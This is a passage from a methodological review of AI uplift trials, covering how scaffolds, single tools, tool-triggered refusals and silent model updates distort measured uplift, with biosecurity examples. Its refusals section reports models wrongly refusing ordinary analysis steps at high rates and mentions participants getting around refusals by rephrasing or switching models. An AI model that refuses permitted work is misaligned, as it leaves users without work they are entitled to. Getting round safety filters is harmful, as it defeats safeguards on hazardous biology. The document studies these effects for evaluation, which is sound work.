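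Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, looked for the same pattern in nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the task, the AI model, the scaffold and the interaction between each pair. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between AI models. The data don't show whether scaffolds or AI models differ more in overall strength across tasks. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without making it better on average.

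The 84% leaves about a one in six chance that the pattern is reversed. The most important data are also sparse, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds and the same combination was rarely run more than once.

The finding matters for uplift because a trial usually tests people on specific tasks, such as choosing DNA fragments for a cloning plan. Two scaffolds with equal benchmark averages could differ a lot on such a task. Someone who can try both is also better off than either average suggests.

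Hardy and colleagues also calculate how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates run from 0.15 for a benchmark of web browsing to 0.85 for one about reproducing scientific papers. The first is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Adding tasks barely helps when agreement is low. With a very large number of tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

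V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/k],

where V(model) is the variance of the models' lasting differences and V(interaction) is the variance from how well particular models and scaffolds fit together. The number of tasks does not appear in this limit, so only more scaffolds can raise it. For the web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153.

Rankings of complete systems (a given model in a given scaffold) were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The leaderboard data are therefore much better evidence for differences between agents than for differences between the underlying models.

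### Why the findings clash

Part of the disagreement arises because Dan and colleagues split the variance of single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails. Most of that variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from luck, so even a large scaffold effect accounts for only a small share of it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate differs by 34 points between the two scaffolds and is 51% overall. The variance of a single outcome is therefore 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. The scaffolds lie 0.17 above and below the average, which gives a variance between them of 0.17², or about 0.029. A change of scaffold that halves the number of solved problems thus explains only 12% of the variance over single attempts.

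Wang and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead split the variance of averages, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the random variation between runs. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 figures, the model, the scaffold and their interaction account for 2.65%, 0.29% and 0.36% of the total variance. Without the task and the run-to-run remainder, that is a ratio of about 80 to 9 to 11, so the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about 20% of the variation between averages. This is close to the 24% in the medical experiment, even though 0.3% and "a quarter" sound contradictory.

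| Variation between averages | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Dan and colleagues, software tasks | 80% | 9% | 11% | not separated |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, software tasks | 3% | 87.5% | 9.5% | not separated |

The last row is still far from the others, partly because of the choice of scaffolds. Including a weaker scaffold makes the scaffold effect larger. In the small example above, we can replace Codex with a scaffold called ZeroClaw and keep the same models and tasks. Qwen scores 0.67 and GPT-OSS 0.36 in ZeroClaw, compared with 0.86 and 0.80 in Claude Code. The scaffold's share of the variation then rises from a sixth to two thirds, and the model's share falls from two thirds to 23%.

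The minimal scaffold built by Zhang, Xu and colleagues lacked features that most current products have. Excluding it lowers the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance from 7.8 to about 3.3. The ratio is still high in large part because the team deliberately picked three models with similar scores, which kept model variance low. The choice of models also raises the ratio in the medical experiment, where the ratio for patient histories is 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with the three that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results.

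Zhang, Xu and colleagues openly limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable leading models. They argue that these are the comparisons people care about when they read a leaderboard. This is fair for someone choosing between the top three models, but less relevant to a regulator who wants to know whether this year's model adds more uplift than last year's, because those two may differ a lot. They also overstate their case when they describe the leaderboard gaps of 34 to 48 points as much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. In SWE-Agent alone, scores on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* run from 6% or less for DeepSeek R1 to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra reasoning.

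How much a scaffold changes scores also depends on the benchmark. An agent that solves 97% of tasks can gain at most three percentage points from a better scaffold, and one that solves almost nothing may score near zero in every scaffold. Most combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.5 and 0.9 on patient histories, so there was room for scores to differ between scaffolds. These histories were also too long for a model to process at once, so how a scaffold found and kept information mattered more.

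A share of variance transfers poorly from a benchmark to an uplift study because it depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. The gap in points between two named scaffolds, for a named model and task, is more useful because a research team can at least ask whether its own participants would be choosing between similar scaffolds.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

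Better models could plausibly make scaffolds unimportant, which would reduce the problem of choosing a configuration. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, tasks that scaffolds used to organise.

The clearest example comes from Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, whose agents had to download trade records from a deliberately unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit the result. In one scaffold, fixed software retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the records, which were identical and correct for all seven models. In a slim scaffold that left these decisions to the model, the four stronger models still scored 1.0 on removing duplicates. Among the weaker models, GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

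However, the task was easy for the stronger models. GPT-5 averaged 0.93 across five types of task in the slim scaffold, but scored zero in its worst run.

The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results also seem to support the claim when measured in percentage points, but less clearly when measured by the proportion of failures removed. Between each model's worst and best scaffolds, the score of Inkling, the weakest model, rose by 7.5 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and GLM-5.3's by 0.9, though the two stronger models had little room to improve. Inkling's failure rate fell from 15.9% to 8.4%, a reduction of 47%, and Kimi K3's fell from 4.0% to 2.3%, a reduction of about 42%. Proportionally, the scaffold mattered almost as much to Kimi K3 as to Inkling. GLM-5.3's failures fell by less, from 28 tasks to 22, or about 21%.

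Each Claude model on *SWE-bench Verified Mini* appears in two scaffolds, which allows a rough test of whether the gap between scaffolds changed over time. The gap was 24 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 16 for Opus 4 (May), 19 for Opus 4.1 (August) and 34 for Sonnet 4.5 (September). There is no sign that it was closing, but with 50 problems and mostly single runs, these differences are weak evidence about any trend. They also mix model sizes and cover only eight months, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

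Zhang, Xu and colleagues reject the claim on theoretical grounds. They compare the scaffold to a controller, which measures a machine's behavior and corrects it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't respond to an error message that the scaffold never passes on. They add that scaffolds have grown more complex as models have improved. They also cite an automated redesign of a scaffold that raised GPT-5.4's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%.

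The argument is sound for information and permissions that only the scaffold can provide, but weaker for planning and self-checking, which a model can do without being told to. The growing complexity of scaffolds is also weak evidence, since developers may be building them for harder jobs, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* describes scaffolds getting simpler.

The evidence therefore supports the claim only for tasks that models have nearly mastered, where the choice between competent scaffolds makes little difference to success. None of these experiments shows that this also holds for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which tests of dangerous capabilities often involve. A proper test would run several generations of models in the same scaffolds, on tasks hard enough that even the newest model often fails.

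### When a person works with the agent

In these experiments, nobody steps in when an agent stops too early. Suppose an agent working on the pond temperatures draws the chart and ends its run without writing the report. A benchmark would score this as a failure, but a participant would probably just type "now write the report".

Much of the difference between scaffolds in the medical experiment came from how often agents gave any answer. Wang and colleagues compared this rate with the quality of answers to questions that every scaffold had answered. They did this for five models on two tasks, clinical calculations and patient histories. Across the ten model-task pairs, the answer rate differed between scaffolds by up to 0.54, while scores on the shared questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of the pairs. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS solved nothing in Codex, using about 0.1 million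 tokens per attempt, and 26% in Claude Code, using about 4 million. It seems to have stopped very early in Codex, and a participant might have fixed this with a short instruction to continue.

The gap between two scaffolds could therefore be much smaller in a human trial than on a benchmark. But people can make up for a scaffold's faults only if they know what is missing. If a scaffold doesn't make the agent test its work, an expert may ask for a test, while a novice may accept the first result. Even an expert can't fix some faults. A participant with a slow agent, for example, can only wait or give up, and ZeroClaw with Qwen ran into the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the clinical calculations.

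Participants can also undo the benefits of a good scaffold. The full scaffold built by Zhang, Xu and colleagues checks the agent's work at every step, but this doesn't help if the participant interrupts the run to save time. Instructions can also conflict. Kapoor and colleagues found that one benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find it, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation as their answer and lost points. A participant who doesn't know the scaffold's hidden instructions could easily cause a similar conflict.

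A human trial adds a person and that person's interactions with the model and the scaffold. An experiment without people can't estimate those interactions, so its 34-point gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gap between two arms of novices. The scaffold might matter less in a human trial because participants rescue failed runs, or more because the better scaffold also keeps them from giving up.

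A scaffold difference that affects only cost on a benchmark can also affect success in a trial that limits tokens. The agents in SWE-Bench Pro V2 had a time limit but no overall token limit. If participants had 2 million tokens for a similar task, the average job with Kimi K3 would fit within the budget in Pi but exceed it in mini-swe-agent. Participants using mini-swe-agent would therefore finish less often, even though the two scaffolds solve nearly the same share of tasks when tokens are unlimited.

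## Experiments that grant or withhold single tools

Two scaffolds usually differ in many ways, so comparing their performance can't show whether a gap comes from permission to run code, a better prompt or a longer time limit. Researchers can isolate the effect of one tool by running the same model in the same scaffold with and without it. Nearly all of these experiments test agents working alone. The tool's effect can be quite different in a human trial, where participants may already have a substitute, such as their own browser.

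### Code execution

An agent that can run code can calculate exactly, repeat an operation thousands of times and test a script before handing it over. If it is analyzing temperature records from several ponds, for example, it can find out by running its script that two ponds have their dates in a different format. But the model has to write each tool call in a fixed format, and the results take up space in its context window.

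Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of a single tool, code execution, in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* They gave six models 1,113 problems in areas such as arithmetic, sorting and scheduling. Each model wrote a program for a problem and then reasoned through what the program would output. The researchers also ran the same program in Python. The models reached the right answer 17.4% of the time by tracing the program themselves, compared with 48.8% when Python ran it. Because the program was identical, the 31-point gap comes from execution alone. Models that reasoned in ordinary language without writing a program scored 17.2%, so writing code without running it gained almost nothing.

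The gap is probably smaller for a current model on everyday work, because the models tested were mostly small or old and the problems suited a computer. On the other hand, the models never received error messages, so they could not fix faulty programs, and fixing them is much of the benefit of code execution for an agent.

Experiments with full agents give mixed results. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (2025), which has agents condense part of a codebase into a single working file, found that execution tools usually added little, although GPT-5 did much worse without them in one scaffold. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Without code execution, the best model succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, but no model solved even 60% of the tasks on all three attempts.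 Code execution raised accuracy, but the share of tasks solved on all three attempts stayed below 70%.

Code execution can also come in degrees. *OpenGCUA* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and command line. One agent could send batches of clicks and shell scripts but had to fix the order of each batch in advance. Letting the same model write programs that react to intermediate results raised its score from 55.8 to 63.2. Both versions could run code, so a trial report that said only that would not distinguish them.

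### How a calculator can lower a score

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models school maths problems, most padded with irrelevant text. They added the parts of tool use one at a time, with a calculator as the only tool.

| Problems answered correctly (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-style formatting, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
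| Tool calls to a dummy calculator | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

GPT-4.1-mini's score fell 4 points with the formatting and another 38 with the tool-calling procedure, then rose 28 with the working calculator, so the model scored 14 points lower with a calculator than without one. The procedure itself probably accounts for less than 38 points, because the dummy calculator also withholds the result that a call would normally return. This affects how the loss is divided between the steps, but not the 14-point total.

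With the calculator, the three models scored 16 to 40 points lower on the original problems, which had no distracting text. These losses were larger than the models' overall losses, which suggests that distraction is not the main cause, although Zhang, Xiong and colleagues present the loss as a weakness in the face of distracting text. More likely, the models could already do school arithmetic, so the calculator gave them new ways to fail and little new ability. The loss was at most 2.5 points on questions that required finding evidence in a text, where the agent also had search tools. All three models are weak by current standards, and a model trained heavily on tool calls would probably lose much less.

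### DISSECT: the same biology with and without code

An agent may fail a biology benchmark because its model lacks the biological knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but can't carry out the analysis in code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tries to separate these explanations with DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks for agents. The set includes two matched pairs of tasks, spanning molecular biology and reasoning about biosecurity. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires code.

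Some models scored near the top of the scale on the version without code and near the bottom on the version with it. The models' ranking could also reverse. On tasks that mostly required reasoning, code tools could lower scores, perhaps for the same reasons the calculator did.

This result is compatible with Tong and colleagues' finding that running code helped greatly, because the two experiments changed different things. Tong and colleagues changed whether a program ran, while DISSECT's matched pairs changed whether the task needed one. Requiring code adds a step at which the model can fail, but a model that does badly on the version of a task that needs code would not do better on that version without its code tools.

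The distinction matters for uplift because a model that knows the science but can't write the analysis code may be a good adviser and a poor agent. Suppose model A scores 90 on the version without code and 10 on the version with it, while model B scores 70 and 60. A trial with a chat assistant might find more uplift from A, and a trial with an agent might find more from B. A's low score as an agent would give a regulator little reassurance, because a participant who can program could make up for A's weakness, and so might a better scaffold. A gap in scientific knowledge would probably require more training of the model.

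There are only two matched pairs, and the paper calls its evidence preliminary and makes its wider conclusions depend on whether the findings generalise. A fall from near the ceiling to near the floor is too large to be ordinary noise, but a single fault in a coded task, such as a missing file, could cause it in several models at once. Kapoor and colleagues often found such obstacles on other benchmarks. Changes in the models' ranking are even weaker evidence, because models near the ceiling are almost tied and a small difference can reorder them.

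### Web browsing

Browsing gives a model facts it never learned or that have changed since its training. It can also bring in a page about the wrong version of a program or an unrelated subject that shares a keyword.

The best on-off test of web access is by Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, a set of 500 programming tasks, many of which need information from outside the codebase. They ran eight models in the same basic workflow with and without web search and a page reader, and blocked pages that would have given away the solution. Seven models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points, and one got worse by 0.7. The average gain was about 1.6 points. Across the 32 combinations of model and task type, browsing raised scores in 20 and lowered them in 10. It helped most with specialised scientific software, where the average gain was about 3.4 points. In one failure, the agent searched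 for advice about a newer version of a web framework than the project used, and applied a method that did not work with the older version.

Encouraging an agent to search the web had a larger effect than just permitting it to. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex with its normal prompt and with one that encouraged it to use the web while coding. With the second prompt, it made 2.8 times as many web searches and its average score rose from 48.5 to 56.7. This 8.2-point gain isn't strictly comparable with the 1.6-point effect of permission, because it comes from one model in a different scaffold. Still, a novice may get little from an agent's web access if neither the novice nor the system prompt tells the agent to look things up.

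Browsing seems to add more on questions of fact, but some of the gain can come from leaked answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent with search on and off. Search raised correct answers from 23 to 37 on 149 very hard questions, and accuracy from 28.5% to 40.6% on a large set of specialist medical questions. However, the agent sometimes found a page that contained both the question and its answer. They estimate that leaks of various kinds inflate scores by up to 4%. Leaks do not always matter, though, as Google's research agent opened such pages for 60 of 100 medical exam questions but scored 99% with search and 97% without.

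*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-Max with and without web access on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, which have no published solution for a search to find. An AI judge counted five as solved in each condition, but only two were the same. The number with substantial partial progress was 59 without web access and 68 with it, though much of that difference could be chance because each problem was run only once per condition. Switching the same model between two scaffolds, both without web access, also changed this number by nine.

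Browsing may also make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but made models 12.8% worse at declining questions that have no answer. Novices probably ask more unanswerable questions than experts, because they often leave out details the answer depends on.

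### Browsing when the control arm has the internet

Switching off browsing in a benchmark removes all web access. In most uplift trials, however, participants in both the control and AI arms have internet access. If the research team switches off the agent's browsing, participants in the AI arm can still search for themselves and paste in what they find, so the trial measures the gain from having the agent do the searching.

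Suppose novices score 30 with web search alone. The invented scores below are for novices with an agent.

| Average score (invented figures) | Agent can't browse | Agent can browse | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant has no internet | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Participant has the internet | 52 | 57 | 5 |

A benchmark gain is similar to the 15-point gain in the first row, but the trial would measure the 5-point gain in the second. Uplift over web search would be 22 points without the agent's browsing and 27 with it. The gains in the two rows might be closer for people who don't know what to search for, because their own browser would help them less.

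An answer that is already online inflates an agent's score on a benchmark. In a trial, it can instead shrink the measured uplift, because people in the control arm may find the same page, which raises the average scores of both arms.

Some teams might keep the AI arm offline for security while the control arm uses the internet as usual, but the trial would then estimate the effect of replacing the internet with an agent. It could show no uplift even if the agent would help anyone who also had internet access, which almost any real user would have.

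### File access

An agent with file access can read a participant's data without the participant pasting it in, keep notes that survive when the scaffold compresses the conversation, and save a finished document in the working folder. It can also overwrite the only copy of the data or fill its context window with irrelevant files.

No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have withheld file access altogether while keeping the model fixed, perhaps because a coding agent without file access cannot change the code. The nearest test, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), compared two coding agents, each with three sets of tools: its usual tools, a command line without file-editing tools, and only a tool for running code. For each agent and task type, the share of tasks solved differed by less than three percentage points across the three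 sets. Costs varied more. On computation tasks, Claude Code cost 25% less with only the code tool than with the cheaper of the other two sets.

All three versions could still change any file by running a command or a short program, so the experiment removed a tool but not the permission to change files. An uplift trial could easily do the same by accident. If the team disables "edit file" but leaves the command line, participants' agents lose very little, and a finding that file editing makes no difference would be misleading.

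A search tool can help an agent even when it already has access to every file. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested a coding agent with and without a searchable index of the codebase, keeping everything else the same. The agent solved 50.4% of valid attempts with the index and 41.9% without it, and took an average of 28 turns instead of 36. An index would probably be much less useful to a novice working with a single data file.

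File access probably helps people more than these figures show, because novices without it have to copy data and results by hand and can make mistakes that no benchmark measures.

### Outside services and the limits of a null result

A connection to an outside service can give an agent a database, a specialist program or the ability to take actions such as booking a room or placing an order. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, predicts that agents will coordinate several specialised biological tools across a whole workflow, from planning experiments to automating the laboratory. This could help a novice who doesn't know that the right tool exists, but it could also hurt, because an agent can choose the wrong service, misread its output or take an irreversible action.

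RAND observes that few benchmarks test whether agents can select and use specialised biological tools. Published experiments that switch outside services on and off for the same model are hard to find. *E-Bench* comes closest, but it gives every agent the services and varies only code execution. Zheng and colleagues simulated the services because tests on real ones are expensive, raise privacy and data safety problems, and become hard to reproduce as the services change.

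Researchers running human trials have further reasons to exclude outside services. An agent with a working account can spend money, send messages to strangers or upload participants' data to a company that has no agreement with the study. If the task concerns something dangerous, a real connection might help a participant do harm, and even the agent's queries could reveal hazardous information to outsiders. Safety and legal reviewers are therefore likely to restrict outside services before code or files, because wiping a sandbox undoes what an agent does with code and files but not the orders it has placed or the messages it has sent. The Active Site trial blocked email and messaging in both arms. *CWE-bench* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, goes further and confines each agent to a container that can connect only to the model.

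These precautions are sensible, but people outside the trial don't have to follow them. A null result with a restricted agent therefore applies only to the permissions granted, and doesn't show what the same novices could do with a connected database. Withholding a service matters most if it would have carried out the step where participants failed, and very little if no service could have done that step for them.

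A team can still count how often agents tried to reach a blocked service without opening the connection. If half of them tried to reach the same database, the null result is weak evidence about unrestricted use. The team could also supply simulated services to see whether a novice's agent chooses the right one and sends it a sensible request, though this can't establish that the real service's answer would have worked.

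### Refusals that tools trigger

In DISSECT, a tool interface triggered refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the tools but kept the scientific content the same. A low score with tools may therefore reflect a safety filter or the model's own tendency to refuse, rather than its capability.

Tools can have this effect because filters examine the text that enters and leaves the model, and tools add a lot of text. A request to carry out an analysis may look more dangerous than a request to explain one, and opening a file adds raw data to the text being filtered. A long run also creates more chances for a refusal. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, a run of 30 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.99³⁰).

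LatchBio, a biology software company, examined refusals in 10,552 runs with Claude Fable 5.1. On biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost at once. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands, and in 40% of these cases the model had opened a common type of biological data file. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi scaffold and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Outside biosecurity, Claude Opus 5 had refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi, so a team can't assume that the scaffold with fewer refusals for one model will also have fewer for another.

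Refusals can hide a tool's benefit. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without code and refuses none. With code, it refuses 40, solves 42 and fails 18. Its score has fallen by 8 points, although it solved 70% of the tasks it attempted. That 70% may overstate its ability, because the refused tasks may have been the hardest. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 42, if it failed every refused task, to 82, if it solved them all. Reporting this range shows how much uncertainty the refusals create. LatchBio had trouble comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 because of refusals, since Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark.

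Benchmarks differ in how they count refusals. *CWE-bench* counts a request that the provider's filter blocks as a failure. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of biological images, sorts runs by whether they delivered a file, ended without one, crashed or were blocked by the provider's filter. It ran six agents on the same model, and filters blocked two of them, Claude Code and Codex, on a task involving a virus. Counting refusals as failures is right for a study of what a released product does for its users, but a study of what people could do if they got around the filter needs to count refusals separately.

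Human trials need a more detailed record of refusals than benchmarks do, because a participant can continue after a refusal by rephrasing the request, switching models or finishing the step by hand. The study software can log the time of each refusal, the tool in use and what the participant did next. The team should also record whether the provider's filter blocked the request or the model itself declined, since switching off the filter would remove only the filter's blocks. Somebody has to read the replies to find the model's own refusals, because the software can't distinguish a polite refusal from any other answer.

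After the sessions, the team can resend each refused request to the same model, several times with the tools and several times without. If the refusals mostly disappear without the tools, as they did in DISSECT, the tool interface probably caused them.

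## When the model changes during the study

Resending a refused request after a trial only helps if the provider still offers the model that refused it. One of the 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was on a team planning a cybersecurity study, which had noticed that public models could run code and install Python tools. Later, what looked like the same model refused far more often. The researcher blamed an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier snapshot, the fixed version of the model from before the change. The researcher warned that a team that didn't notice such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

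### The interviews

Paskov and colleagues held the interviews in July and August 2025. They began with researchers who had published uplift studies, asked them to suggest others, and approached 53 people. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two members of the team independently coded each transcript for themes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies were about biology, and three will probably never be published because of security or commercial secrecy. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews contain little about how providers decide when to change a model.

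The team sorted the problems into nine challenges and rated how specific each one is to language models. Recruitment, for example, got the lowest rating because trials in other fields face it too and the usual remedies mostly work. The team gave the highest rating only to keeping the treatment as specified (intervention fidelity), because the treatment can change mid-trial, silently and for only some participants, and earlier trials offer little or no precedent.

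The rating is the team's judgement and may be slightly too strong. Trials of medical software already have to deal with updates, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites clinical standards that call for version numbers and a plan for handling updates. The newer problem seems to be that the company making the change often has no part in the trial and may not know it exists.

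### What can change without notice

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts of a deployed AI system that a provider can change without changing the system's public name. The table draws on this list and adds scaffold updates, prices and rate limits, which matter for agents. The right-hand column gives plausible effects, not findings.

| What changes | What a trial team might see |
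|---|---|
| Model weights, through further training | Better or worse answers to the same question |
| Numerical precision, which providers lower to save computing power | Slightly more errors, perhaps only on long calculations |
| System prompt | A different tone, or a different preferred method |
| Safety filters | More or fewer blocked requests |
| Tools and search sources | An agent that can no longer open a page it used last week |
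| Routing between models | Uneven quality from one request to the next |
| Reasoning budget | Faster and shallower answers, or slower and more careful ones |
| Scaffold version | New approval dialogs or a different way of compressing long conversations |
| Price | Fewer agent steps for the same study budget |
| Rate limits | Participants who wait, or give up, at busy times |

Researchers can't rely on providers to announce these changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models to developers. Eight published release notes, but the notes covered new models and prices much better than changes in how existing models behave. Only two of the nine explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek used the same model name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over 19 months.

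Identifying the model version is harder in trials that use ordinary chat products. Seven of the companies also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot it used. A participant's screen may show a family name such as "GPT-5", which can cover several snapshots.

### Measured changes behind a fixed name

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. This is the best-known evidence of such changes, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

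In a more recent case, responses changed even under a dated snapshot, which should be more stable than a general model name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models how much to invest in a startup, and varied only the founder's name and university. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 answered 5,400 such requests in September 2025 and another 5,400 in September 2026, with identical prompts. A joint test of nine effects of the founder's gender, origin and university on the amount showed a difference between the two dates (P = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a 0.30 advantage for French names over white American names disappeared.

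This could be ordinary variation, so Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and found no detectable difference from the September 2026 results. That makes a real change over the year more likely, but the evidence is not overwhelming. When the analysis treats the 36 founder names as the units, none of the nine effects individually changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. The 2025 records also don't include the model name that OpenAI's system returned, so identifying the model depends on the code that made the requests. Even if the change is real, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company replaced the model or changed how it ran it.

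A year is longer than most trials, so the five-week repeats are more relevant to uplift studies. Facchini tested five models twice under the same names, and three showed no reliable change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have changed, but it was also unstable within a single run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed. Its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and the difference remained significant after correction. One clear change among five models is too few to estimate how often models change, but it shows that a trial as long as Active Site's could be affected.

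Other reports point the same way but are harder to interpret:

- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect with a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 and none in June. It concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. But there were only eight runs in each month, and all eight June results were exactly zero, which might also point to a technical fault.
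- According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a general name that the provider can redirect to newer versions, so this was not a failure of a pinned snapshot.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) detected a change between June and August in a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic documents as fixed. One component of the measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so an average over both could have hidden much of the change.

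None of these studies measured how much a model helped a person. A model's preferences among startup founders could change while its advice to a novice about growing cells stayed the same. The studies are evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, but they can't show how much uplift would change.

### New models near the end of the Active Site trial

The dates of model changes are rarely public, but they are for the Active Site trial of novices in a biology laboratory, which found no clear effect on its main outcome. Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm new models from the three chosen vendors during the trial. GPT-5 was added on 7 August 2025 (study day 28 of 39) and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August (study day 35). Each study day was one laboratory session. The internet arm had no access to either model.

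| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the model available | 28 to 39 | 35 to 39 |
| Share of all 39 sessions | 12 (31%) | 5 (13%) |
| Share of the 17 sessions in which participants could work on measuring RNA | 12 (71%) | 5 (29%) |

These are shares of sessions in which participants could have used the models, and actual use may have been much lower. The older models also remained part of the treatment, so the trial never tested GPT-5 alone. One figure caption dates the first use of GPT-5 to week 5, which conflicts with an arrival on 7 August, in the trial's seventh week. The percentages above use the dates in the method description.

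The last row differs so much because the tasks opened at different times. Participants could start cloning early in the trial, but the RNA task opened only at session 23. People therefore did the RNA task mostly with GPT-5 available, even though average exposure was 31%.

Growing cells is close to the opposite case. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day 31 of the trial's 53 calendar days, roughly a week before GPT-5 arrived. Since 69% succeeded in the end, about seven in ten of the successes came too early for GPT-5 to have contributed. If the AI arm's lead on this task is real, it must therefore come largely from the older models.

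Comparing success rates before and after GPT-5's arrival can mislead about its effect, because the people still working on a task in August were not a random sample of those who started it. Suppose 100 people attempt a task, and half of them have a 20% chance of success each week while the others have a 5% chance. In the first week, 12.5% succeed. By the seventh week, about 13 of the faster group and 37 of the slower group are still trying, so only 8.9% of those remaining succeed. If a new model then raised everyone's chance by a quarter, the rate would be 11.2%, which is still lower than the old model's rate in the first week.

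The bias can also run the other way. Participants could attempt virus production only after growing cells successfully, so those who used GPT-5 for that task had already shown some skill. They had also practiced in the laboratory for weeks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of AI on individual tasks from timing, prerequisites and participants' choices about what to attempt.

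Comparing the two arms only after 7 August doesn't solve the problem, because the people still working by then may no longer be comparable across arms. If the older models helped some people finish early, those people would be missing from the AI arm's August group, while similar people in the internet arm would still be trying.

A better analysis would compare everyone in both arms on whether they had succeeded by the end of session 27. This preserves the random assignment and estimates the effect of the original models over those 27 sessions. It works well for growing cells but badly for measuring RNA, because participants had only five sessions for that task before GPT-5 became available.

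### Even and uneven changes

Active Site randomised all its participants in one batch, and the paper gives a single arrival date for each new model. The change was therefore even, in the sense that everyone in the AI arm could use the new model from the same point in the trial. An even change preserves the comparison with the internet arm, because chance alone still decided who was in which arm. But it alters the estimand. If c₁ is the configuration in the first session and c₃₉ the one in the last, the trial estimates

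U(c₁, …, c₃₉) = E[Y(c₁, …, c₃₉)] − E[Y(0)],

which is the effect of having that sequence of configurations over eight weeks. Paskov and colleagues call this exposure to a changing system over a specified time horizon. It is a perfectly good quantity, but it isn't the uplift from any one model in the sequence.

When the model changes during a study, each model's contribution depends on when participants get it, so the measured uplift is generally not an average of the models' separate uplifts weighted by sessions. A model introduced after most participants have finished can add little, however good it is, while one introduced when everyone is stuck on a step could account for most of the effect. The change may also slow participants down if prompts that worked with the old model stop working.

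An uneven change gives participants different versions at the same point in the study. This can happen when a provider releases an update to paying customers first, or when only some participants' software updates automatically. As with any mixture of versions, the comparison with a control arm is still valid, but comparisons within the AI arm can be badly misleading. For instance, if engineers get the update before biologists, engineers may appear to benefit more from AI.

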